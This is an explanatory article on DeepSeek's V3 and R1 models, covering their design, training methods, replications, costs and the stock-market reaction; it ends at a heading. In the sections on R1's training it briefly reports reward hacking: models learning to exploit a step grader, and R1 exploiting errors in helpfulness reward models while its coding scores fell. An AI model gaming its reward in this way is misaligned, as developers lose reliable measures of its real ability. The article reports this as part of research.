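# DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models as evidence on how fast followers catch up in AI

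## What DeepSeek released and what the episode is used to test

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. On 26 December 2024 it released V3, a language model of the kind used in chatbots, and on 20 January 2025 it released R1, which it made by training V3 further to work through problems step by step. On many published tests the two came close to the best models then available from American companies. DeepSeek estimated that the computing for V3's training cost under $6 million, and it trained the model in China, to which the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips since 2022. A week after R1's release, shares in the American chipmaker Nvidia fell by about 17% in a day. People have since variously cited the episode as proof that a lead in AI lasts only months, that the chip restrictions failed, or that the restrictions work.

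### The company

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded in 2015 and that uses AI to predict market movements. In 2021, Liang began buying thousands of Nvidia processors for an AI project that acquaintances took for a hobby, according to *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup* (Ma, 2025). The US had not yet limited such sales to China. High-Flyer ended up with 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, more than any other Chinese firm outside the technology giants, according to a July 2024 interview with Liang published in English by ChinaTalk as *Deepseek*.

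Liang said in an earlier interview, Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), that he set up DeepSeek as a separate company that year because its models had no direct connection with finance. His stated goal was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human ability in all areas. High-Flyer paid for everything, and DeepSeek took no outside investment until 2026. "Money has never been the problem for us," Liang said in the 2024 interview, adding that the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips.

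Specialists knew of the company long before the public did. Its V2 model, released in May 2024, cost about one-seventieth as much to run as GPT-4 Turbo, from the American company OpenAI, and ByteDance, Alibaba and other large Chinese companies cut their own prices in response. But five months before V3, Liang estimated in his interview that the best Chinese developers still needed about four times as much computing power as the leaders to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to weaker model designs and training methods, and another factor of two to getting less out of their data.

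### How a language model is made

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first and longest stage of training, the developer feeds it an enormous amount of text, split into words or parts of words called tokens. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. After trillions of these predictions, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, which requires considerable grammar, factual knowledge and even arithmetic. This base model does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring rule grades them, and the software makes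 high-scoring answers more likely.

V3 has 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), text prediction took about 96% of the chip time, and the training that turned the base model into a usable assistant took about 0.2%.

R1 is a reasoning model, which is a language model given a further round of reinforcement learning so that it writes out a long chain of steps before it answers. The method suits problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics and code. The model makes many attempts, the program checks them, and training reinforces the steps that led to correct answers. OpenAI released the first well-known model of this type, o1-preview, in September 2024, and R1 followed about four months later.

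Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argued that this second stage was then so new that gains came cheaply. He wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 was enough for a huge improvement, so several companies could make a good reasoning model if they already had a strong base model. An early replication supports both claims. On 25 January 2025, five days after R1's release, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported that they had trained a small public model on only 8,000 mathematics problems and doubled its score on the AIME, an American competition exam, from 16.7% to 33.3%. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025), which describes the experiment, gives R1's own score on that exam as 79.8%. The training method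 was reproduced within days, but on a much smaller base model than R1's.

A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Only specialised chips, mostly Nvidia's, can perform enough of them in a reasonable time. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips, and the first stage of training alone took almost two months. More compute makes models better in a fairly regular way. In an example with invented figures, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, supposes that a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Each further gain of 20 percentage points requires a model that costs ten times as much, so a developer with few chips soon can't improve its models further by adding compute.

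Algorithmic progress, meaning better designs and training methods, reduces the compute needed to reach any fixed level of ability each year. In early 2025, Amodei guessed that the reduction was fourfold a year. At that rate, a follower, meaning a developer that reaches a level after someone else has shown it, needs a quarter of the leader's compute if it trains a year later, and a sixteenth if it trains two years later. So some catching up takes no special brilliance. But the leader has the same savings available, and normally uses them to train a still better model. Matching the leader's level from last year is therefore a different achievement from matching its current level, and much of the argument about DeepSeek comes from confusing the two.

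### Open weights

DeepSeek published the parameters of both models, making them open-weight, so anyone can download them, run them on their own hardware and alter them. Mercer and colleagues point out that the models are not fully open source, because DeepSeek did not release its training data. DeepSeek first released V3 under its own licence, which allowed commercial use but ruled out military applications, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek V3 emerges as China's most powerful open source language model*. It released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence with almost no conditions. In its announcement of R1, DeepSeek (2025) invited others to practise distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model. It also released six small models distilled from R1.

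*Assembly of Experts* (Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues, 2025) describes how the German consultancy TNG combined parameters from R1 with those of an updated V3, without further training. The resulting hybrid was about as capable as R1 and used some 40% fewer tokens per answer. An open-weight release therefore helps other developers catch up too, because everyone with enough hardware has the same model on the same day.

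### The updates of 2025

DeepSeek kept revising the two models through 2025. The dates and scores below come from DeepSeek's *Change Log*. The four-digit suffixes are release dates in month-day order.

| Date in 2025 | Model | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | V3-0324 | Better at code and reasoning; score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, up from 59.1 to 68.4 |
| 28 May | R1-0528 | Longer reasoning; score on the 2025 AIME up from 70.0 to 87.5 |
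| 21 August | V3.1 | One model that can answer at once or reason first, in place of separate V3 and R1 lines |
| 1 December | V3.2 | Finished form of an experimental version of 29 September, with a cheaper way of handling long texts |

When it announced V3.2, DeepSeek (2025) claimed that the model performed at the level of GPT-5, then OpenAI's flagship. All four models descend from the V3 released in December 2024. DeepSeek did not release a new, larger base model until V4, on 24 April 2026, so the improvements of 2025 mostly show how much an existing base model can gain from further training.

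### The reaction

V3 came out the day after Christmas, and at first mainly specialists noticed. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared it with Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model. V3 looked stronger to him, though it had taken only 2.8 million GPU-hours to train, compared with 30.8 million for Llama (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). In a comment that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Karpathy called V3 potentially "a highly impressive display of research and engineering under resource constraints".

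The public reaction came a month later, after DeepSeek released R1 and a free chatbot app. By Monday 27 January the app had overtaken OpenAI's ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store. That day Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17%, erasing $593 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any company in Wall Street's history, as Carew, Cooper and Banerjee reported in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. The technology-heavy Nasdaq lost 3.1%. Power companies also fell, because investors had been counting on data centres to buy their electricity. Vistra dropped 28.3% and Constellation Energy 20.8%. Losses across chips, power and infrastructure exceeded $1 trillion, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside down* (2025).

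Investors sold because they reasoned that if good models need far less computing, AI companies will buy fewer chips and build fewer data centres. Amodei called the fall "baffling", because developers have always spent efficiency gains on training better models and would do so again. A fund manager with a large holding of Nvidia shares also told Carew and colleagues that the market had overreacted. Both had an interest in saying so. But the timing alone makes the share price a poor guide to the models, because DeepSeek had published V3's training cost a month earlier and R1 itself a week earlier, and nothing technical changed on 27 January. The fall reflected a sudden change in how many chips investors expected to be sold, and gives no information about how far DeepSeek was behind the leaders.

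Politicians and rivals responded just as quickly. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 a "Sputnik moment" for AI, after the Soviet satellite that started the space race in 1957, and President Trump called DeepSeek a "wakeup call". OpenAI cut prices and released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January. Mercer and colleagues also report that Italy blocked the app pending a privacy investigation and the US Navy banned its use.

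### The claim under test

The episode matters beyond the stock market because many people draw an inference from it about how long a lead in AI lasts. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given date, and the lag is the time between the leader's release at some level of capability and a follower's release at that level. If a company with restricted access to chips could reach the frontier with a lag of a few months, then whoever first builds very powerful AI should expect others to have it a few months later. The leader would then have little time to make the system safe, agree on rules for it or gain any lasting advantage from it. Liang took a similar view of commercial secrecy. He said in 2024 that the protection a company gets from keeping its models closed is "temporary", though he added that replication still takes time and money. Amodei, by contrast, thinks a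 temporary lead might become durable, because powerful AI systems could help build their successors. Whether DeepSeek's record supports the inference depends on the answers to three questions.

The figure of under $6 million is a final-run cost, covering only the computing for the one training run that produced V3. DeepSeek stated in the same report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. A newcomer repeating this work would have to pay the development cost, which includes those experiments, staff and hardware, so this cost determines how many followers there can be. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, the researcher Nathan Lambert warned against using the final-run cost to estimate the development cost. He also expected that many teams, now that they knew models like o1 were possible, would build their own for a tenth of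 what OpenAI had spent. The low price that DeepSeek charged R1's users is weak evidence about either cost.

DeepSeek described R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1" and V3 as comparable to the leading closed models. Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, judged V3 to be near the level of American models seven to ten months older. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because the lag depends on which American model is used for comparison, which tests are trusted, and whether the count starts from the end of training or from release. A lag between releases also compares only public models. If the leader has a better unreleased model, the true gap is larger, and outsiders cannot measure it.

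American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that these rules may be speeding up Chinese progress, since scarcity pushes engineers to use chips more efficiently. Amodei replied to this line of argument that DeepSeek had tens of thousands of good chips, many of them shipped before the rules covered them, and that scarcity was not the main reason for its ingenuity. The two accounts fit the events of January 2025 about equally well, but they lead to different predictions. If scarcity breeds efficiency, DeepSeek should have kept pace as the rules tightened and its rivals' stocks of chips grew. If the rules simply take time to have an effect, it should have fallen further behind.

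## What DeepSeek's own papers say about how the models were made

DeepSeek published a long technical paper with each model, and most of what outsiders know about how it made V3 and R1 comes from these two papers. Readers can use them in the dispute over scarcity to separate savings that any developer would want from savings that DeepSeek needed because its chips were restricted. But the papers are the company's own account, and outsiders can't confirm some of the central numbers.

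### A large model that uses a small part of itself

V3 is a transformer, the standard design for language models, with 61 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then transforms each token separately. An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token, but V3 has a mixture-of-experts design. In all but the first three layers, DeepSeek divided the feed-forward part into 256 small networks called experts and added one more expert that processes every token.

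A component called the router scores the 256 experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. The layer then adds the outputs of those eight, weighted by their scores, to the output of the shared expert. As a result, only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters are used for each token. The amount of arithmetic per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters used, so this design is the main way V3 saves training compute. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's dense model, uses 11 times as many parameters per token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. The design does not save memory, because the chips must still hold all 671 billion parameters.

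Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. This overloads the chips that hold those experts and leaves others idle. The usual remedy is to penalise imbalance during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias term, a number that the router adds to the expert's score only when selecting the top eight experts. After each training step, the software lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of every underloaded one by the same amount.

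To test this, DeepSeek trained a model of 229 billion parameters twice, once with the penalty and once with bias terms. With bias terms, the model's score rose from 40.2 to 46.3 on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, but fell from 68.3 to 67.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In smaller experiments, a penalty on imbalance across a whole batch of texts, instead of within each text, worked as well as the bias terms. The benefit therefore seems to come from letting individual texts use the experts unevenly, and a competitor could get it without copying DeepSeek's method.

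### Compressing the model's working memory

When a language model generates text, its attention layers use two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. Recomputing them at each step would be slow, so the software stores them, which takes more memory as the text gets longer. Each of V3's attention layers has 128 parallel "heads", and each head has a 128-number key and a 128-number value for every token. The standard design would store all 32,768 of these numbers per token in every layer.

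V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses each token's keys and values into a single list of 512 numbers, plus 64 that record the token's position. Learned matrices reconstruct the keys and values from the compressed list. The model therefore stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, about one fifty-seventh of the standard amount. Other developers had their own ways to reduce this storage, so V3's advantage over them was smaller.

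This technique mainly saves memory when the model is running and does little to reduce the cost of the first stage of training. But it matters a great deal for a reasoning model, which writes thousands of tokens per answer and has to produce millions of answers during reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict the next two tokens instead of just the next one. The extra prediction improved most test scores in DeepSeek's experiments. It also lets the model propose two tokens at once and then check the second. The second token was acceptable 85% to 90% of the time, which made generation about 1.8 times as fast.

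### Training with 8-bit numbers

Developers usually train language models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's heavy arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed of each calculation and reduces memory use. Training still takes the same amount of compute, measured in operations, but that compute costs less.

An 8-bit format is imprecise because it can represent at most 256 different values. A single unusually large number can force the software to squeeze all the others into a few of those values. DeepSeek therefore rescaled numbers in small groups, typically of 128, so that an outlier affects only its own group. It also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products, which in one test produced errors of almost 2%. To reduce these errors, its software moved the running totals to a more precise part of the chip after every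 128 products. DeepSeek kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, at higher precision throughout.

In trial runs on models of about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error in 16-bit training. But when DeepSeek used a coarser grouping for one type of number, a 16-billion-parameter model failed to train.

### Hiding the traffic between chips

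The mixture-of-experts design reduces computation but requires more communication between chips. DeepSeek spread the experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, so the system had to send tokens between chips and return the results. Without countermeasures, the chips would have spent about as much time on this communication as on computing. The H800's slower links made the problem worse. Data moved at 160 gigabytes per second between chips in the same server, and at only 50 between servers.

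To reduce the time lost to communication between chips, DeepSeek first limited each token to experts in at most four servers. A token crosses the slow network once for each server and then travels over the faster internal links to the right chips. DeepSeek also used a schedule called DualPipe. Training alternates between a forward pass, which makes predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. DualPipe pairs a forward step for one batch of text with a backward step for another, so that the chips compute on one while the other's data is in transit. Nearly all the communication then took place during computation, but this required keeping two copies of the parameters and reserving 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data.

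The engineers also saved enough memory to avoid tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits single calculations across several chips and so needs fast links between them.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper from the company, presents all of these choices as fitted to the hardware. But only the measures for handling traffic between chips directly address the H800's weakness relative to the H100, and even these would help on unrestricted chips, where the network between servers is also slow. Fewer parameters per token, a smaller memory store and 8-bit arithmetic save money on any chip. A company short of chips has more reason to develop these methods, so the V3 paper is compatible with the idea that scarcity leads to efficiency. But the paper is weak evidence for that idea, because companies with plenty of chips wanted the same savings.

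### How much of V3 was new

Little of V3's basic design was new. Google researchers had built mixture-of-experts language models since 2017. DeepSeek published its own version, with many small experts and a shared one, in January 2024, and combined it with latent attention in V2 that May. V2 had 236 billion parameters and used 21 billion per token. The bias terms that V3 uses to balance the load across experts came from an August 2024 paper, and its method of predicting several tokens at once came from work at Meta earlier that year. Other groups had already trained smaller models with 8-bit numbers.

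DeepSeek claims that with V3 it was the first to use bias terms in place of the usual penalty, and the first to show that 8-bit training works on an extremely large model. It also developed DualPipe, building on earlier schedules. The rest of the achievement was making these parts work together in a model nearly three times V2's size. No failure during the training run forced the engineers to return to an earlier saved version.

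A competent team trying to catch up did not need to invent most of the ingredients, because they were public. But DeepSeek had spent at least a year testing them on smaller models, and a newcomer starting from the published papers in December 2024 would still have had to gain that experience.

### R1-Zero: learning from right and wrong answers

DeepSeek's first reasoning model was an experiment called R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company applied reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model, without first showing it examples of good solutions. DeepSeek gave the model a short instruction to write its reasoning between two markers and then give an answer. A program rewarded correct answers and the right format, but nothing graded the reasoning itself. The program checked mathematics answers against a known solution and checked code by running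 tests.

The training algorithm is group relative policy optimization. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, 16 in this case, and each answer receives a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each answer:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how much they vary. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more probable and those in answers with a negative advantage less probable.

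Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage rises to +3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore works only on problems the model already solves some of the time.

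To keep training stable, the algorithm limits how far each update can go. For each answer it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function holds this ratio within a range set by $\varepsilon$, so the algorithm gains nothing by making a good answer more probable beyond that range. A small additional penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

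The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization, needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. This is hard for long solutions, because the model may later reverse itself. The new algorithm compares answers within a group instead, which saves the memory and computing the second model would use. In DeepSeek's test on a 16-billion-parameter model, the older algorithm did much worse than the new one with its default settings but nearly as well after careful tuning. The new algorithm is therefore easier to use, but reasoning doesn't depend on it.

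DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in total. The model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers. Its answers also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. The word "wait" was almost absent from its reasoning early on and became frequent after step 8,000. Both the score and the length of answers jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length, so some of the gain came from allowing longer answers.

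Nobody showed R1-Zero how to check its work during reinforcement learning, so Guo and colleagues are partly right to present its reasoning as something that emerged by itself. But they also acknowledge that the base model's training text included a large amount of worked reasoning, including some answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning may have mostly strengthened habits the base model already had.

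### Why the base model matters

DeepSeek first tried the method on models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues report that these models made no meaningful progress on AIME and began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Clear gains appeared only with models of 32 billion parameters and above. This fits the advantage formula, since a model that almost never finds a right answer gets almost no training signal.

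Size is only part of the explanation. The same paper reports that Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own finished version. The Hong Kong group that doubled a small model's score within days of R1's release also started from one of Alibaba's mathematics models. Alibaba had given these models extra training in mathematics, which probably helped them produce enough correct answers early on to learn from. Both results fit Amodei's point that this stage is cheap only for a developer that already has a strong base model.

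### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but it mixed Chinese and English, its reasoning was hard to read, and it did poorly on ordinary requests. DeepSeek turned it into R1 in four further stages. The table gives the scores that Guo and colleagues report after each stage on AIME 2024, IF-Eval and AlpacaEval 2.0. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows exact instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses another AI model to judge the quality of general answers.

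| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on V3's base model | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Base model trained on a small set of readable solutions | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | Base model trained on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
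| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

For the first stage, DeepSeek collected solutions from R1-Zero and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. Guo and colleagues warn that R1's well-known lively, first-person reasoning mainly reflects this editing and is not a sign of human-like intelligence. Training on the edited solutions made the model's output easier to read but lowered its AIME score by 19 points.

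The second stage recovered most of that loss through reinforcement learning, with an added reward for staying in one language. DeepSeek then used this model to write about 600,000 correct solutions to reasoning problems, and added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside analysis of the model, points out that in the third stage DeepSeek trained V3's base model on these examples instead of continuing from the second-stage model.

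The last stage combined the automatic checks with reward models, separate models that estimate how helpful or harmless people would find an answer. DeepSeek used these estimates only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps. When trained on them for longer, the model learned to exploit errors in the helpfulness estimates, and its reward kept rising while its programming scores fell.

R1 scored less than two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, and it scored lower on the GPQA science test, with 71.5 against 75.8. R1-Zero, the first experiment, therefore already had most of R1's ability in mathematics and science. The later stages made the model a usable product and improved its programming.

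DeepSeek had a working reasoning model before it released V3, which came out little more than three months after o1-preview. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek used an internal model from the R1 series to generate reasoning examples for V3's final training. In a test on V2.5, an earlier DeepSeek model, training on such examples raised the score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 74.6 to 83.2 and roughly doubled the length of the answers. Nobody outside the company knows how good the internal model was, but DeepSeek got the method working in less time than the gap between the releases of o1-preview and R1 suggests.

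### What DeepSeek took from o1

OpenAI had announced that it used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length, and that longer reasoning gave better answers, but it did not publish the method. DeepSeek therefore knew that the goal was reachable and roughly what approach to try, but had to work out the details itself. Some of the parts already existed. DeepSeek had published group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm, in early 2024, months before o1, and other researchers had improved models by training them on their own correct solutions.

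The new result was that a simple reward for correct final answers is enough, if the base model is strong and training runs long enough. Guo and colleagues also tried two more complicated methods, which failed. Grading each step of the reasoning did not work because steps are hard to define and to check automatically, and because the model learns to exploit the grader. They also tried searching through possible continuations, as chess and Go programs do, but text offers far too many of them. Reporting these failures helps other followers avoid paying for the same experiments.

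### What outsiders can check

Anyone who downloads V3 or R1 can count the parameters and experts, inspect the compressed attention and run the models on tests, so these parts of DeepSeek's account are as reliable as any claim about an AI model can be. Other developers can also test the methods by using them, even if they doubt the company's description of its own training run.

Outsiders can't verify the figure of 14.8 trillion training tokens from the model's parameters, because a model trained on half as much text would have exactly the same size. They also can't see which texts DeepSeek used, or how many experiments failed before the final run. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in use multiplied by the number of tokens, so outsiders who estimate it can verify the parameter count but must rely on DeepSeek for the token count.

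The R1 paper became more informative over time. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, noted that DeepSeek had withheld its data and many of the settings needed to repeat the work. An expanded version of the R1 paper supplies many of these settings, and *Nature* published the work. DeepSeek states that it gave the reviewers its data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the paper has only "xxx" where the public link to the data should be. As a result, even basic facts remain uncertain. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the number of examples in R1's first stage at more than 100,000, while DeepSeek's paper puts it in the thousands.

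### How far others reproduced R1

Most early projects took an easier route than DeepSeek's and distilled R1, training smaller models on its solutions to large sets of problems. Guo and colleagues had compared distillation with reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when trained on R1's solutions instead.

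Other groups soon matched that second result. Zhang and colleagues collected the scores of projects that trained versions of the same 32-billion-parameter model:

| Project | Training examples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own distilled model | 800,000 | 72.6 |
| Light-R1 | about 79,000 | 73.0 |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 68.0 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 16,700 | 63.3 |
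| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 |
| S1k-1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7 |

A thousand well-chosen training examples were enough to reach more than three quarters of DeepSeek's score. The comparison is rough because most of the projects started from a version of the model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, while DeepSeek started from the base model. Only two of the outside projects reported properly removing test questions from their training data. The Light-R1 team found problems from MATH-500 in several public datasets, so scores on that test are less reliable.

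These projects relied on R1 to reproduce DeepSeek's small distilled models, so they provide little evidence of how quickly someone could have built R1 independently.

Projects that repeated the reinforcement learning are better evidence on that point. Zhang and colleagues list 15, from universities, start-ups and large companies such as ByteDance. Those that reported how many problems they used gave numbers between 5,000 and 130,000. The projects, which often used variations on DeepSeek's algorithm, confirmed that rewarding correct answers improves reasoning. But none started from a model with more than 32 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of V3's size, and several started from models that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1.

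The R1 recipe spread within months, but the companies that could use it at a larger scale were those that had already paid to train their own base models. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Alibaba followed the recipe for the larger models in its Qwen 3 series, including one with 235 billion parameters, and the electronics company Xiaomi followed it for a 7-billion-parameter model.

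## What the models cost

DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million for training V3 moved share prices more than any test score did, and people have since called it both a breakthrough and a fiction. The figure is a credible cost for one training run, but it is little help in estimating what DeepSeek spent to be able to carry out that run.

### How DeepSeek reached $5.576 million

DeepSeek counted the chip time and multiplied it by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives this breakdown:

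| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Turning the base model into an assistant | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek did not pay a bill for this amount. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the company mostly runs its own data centres. A rental price is still a fair way to value chip time, because it spreads the purchase price, electricity and upkeep over the hours a chip works. Using a different rate from $2 an hour would change the total only moderately. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes $1.50 to $3.00 for the same kind of chip, which would put V3 between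 $4.2 million and $8.4 million. But a company that had to buy 2,048 chips would need about $61 million before it could start, based on the market price of about $30,000 that Interconnects gives for an H100.

The total excludes earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek acknowledges. It also excludes the training of the internal R1-series model that generated reasoning examples for the last stage of V3's training.

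### What R1 added

The first version of the R1 paper gave no training cost. In January 2025, Patel and colleagues suggested that DeepSeek left it out because it would have revealed more chips than the company's public image allowed for. DeepSeek later gave the cost in a supplement, which the January 2026 version of *DeepSeek-R1* includes. R1-Zero, the experiment that preceded R1, took 512 H800s about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. R1 took the same chips about 80 hours, or 41,000 GPU-hours, and creating the training examples took another 5,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total of 147,000 GPU-hours comes to $294,000.

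Training R1 from V3 cost $294,000, which added about 5% to the cost of V3 and brought the total to about $5.9 million. This bears out Amodei's guess that producing R1 from V3 "was probably very cheap". Like the figure for V3, the $294,000 covers only the final run. It leaves out trial runs on older A100 chips with a 30-billion-parameter model and the methods that DeepSeek tried and abandoned.

Before DeepSeek published this number, *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used in AI, had put R1's added cost at about $1 million. Epoch had to guess how many answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning. Its assumptions imply about 520 million, while the real number for R1-Zero was about 5.3 million. This hundredfold overestimate would have made the cost estimate far less accurate if Epoch had not also assumed that the chips would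 work as efficiently as they had during text prediction.

The chips probably worked much less efficiently. If the 5.3 million answers averaged 4,000 tokens, as Epoch assumed, R1-Zero's training took about 6 × 10²¹ operations, and each chip performed only about 17 trillion a second. That is less than 2% of an H800's maximum speed with 16-bit numbers. The true rate was somewhat higher if the answers were longer. Such rates are normal for reinforcement learning, because the chips spend most of their time generating text one token at a time, and Denain and Wu allow for rates as low as 1%. DeepSeek's figure for R1 is therefore plausible for the work described.

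### Whether the V3 figure is plausible

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. In a mixture-of-experts model only the parameters in use count, which for V3 means 37 billion:

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{operations}$$

The 2.664 million GPU-hours spent training the model to predict text equal about 9.6 billion seconds of chip time. Dividing the total number of operations in that training by this time gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip.

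An H800 can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek's chips ran at about 35% of the 16-bit maximum, or 17% of the 8-bit maximum. (Epoch AI calculated 23% of the 8-bit maximum, but it assumed a slower version of the H800 than DeepSeek later described.) V3's training mostly used 8-bit arithmetic, so 17% is the fairer measure, and it is modest. Epoch argued that the real puzzle is why the run cost so much, and concluded that moving tokens between experts on different chips slowed the computation.

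For comparison, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15 trillion tokens in 30.84 million GPU-hours, according to Willison's *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*. The same calculation gives about 330 trillion operations per second per chip, almost exactly DeepSeek's rate. Anyone who believes that DeepSeek secretly used twice the hours for the same work must also believe that its engineers got half as much out of each chip as Meta's did.

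DeepSeek's later paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, gives a more direct measurement: V3's training processed 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days and 2.67 million GPU-hours, within 0.2% of the published number. The paper also reports 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion under the rule of thumb, because the rule leaves out part of the attention calculation. The higher figure implies that each chip performed 385 trillion operations per second. All these figures come from DeepSeek, so they show only that its numbers are consistent with one another.

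Outsiders still have to trust DeepSeek's token count, as Amodei notes. But even if DeepSeek had trained V3 on twice as much text as it reported, the cost would have been about $11 million, which would still have surprised the market. The reported 14.8 trillion tokens is also an ordinary amount for a model of that period, nearly the same as Llama's.

Some of the disbelief arose because V3 clearly outperformed Llama 3 70B, a smaller Meta model that took about twice as much compute to train. Epoch attributes the difference to V3's better design and perhaps better data. It found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported its costs.

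### From the final run to the development cost

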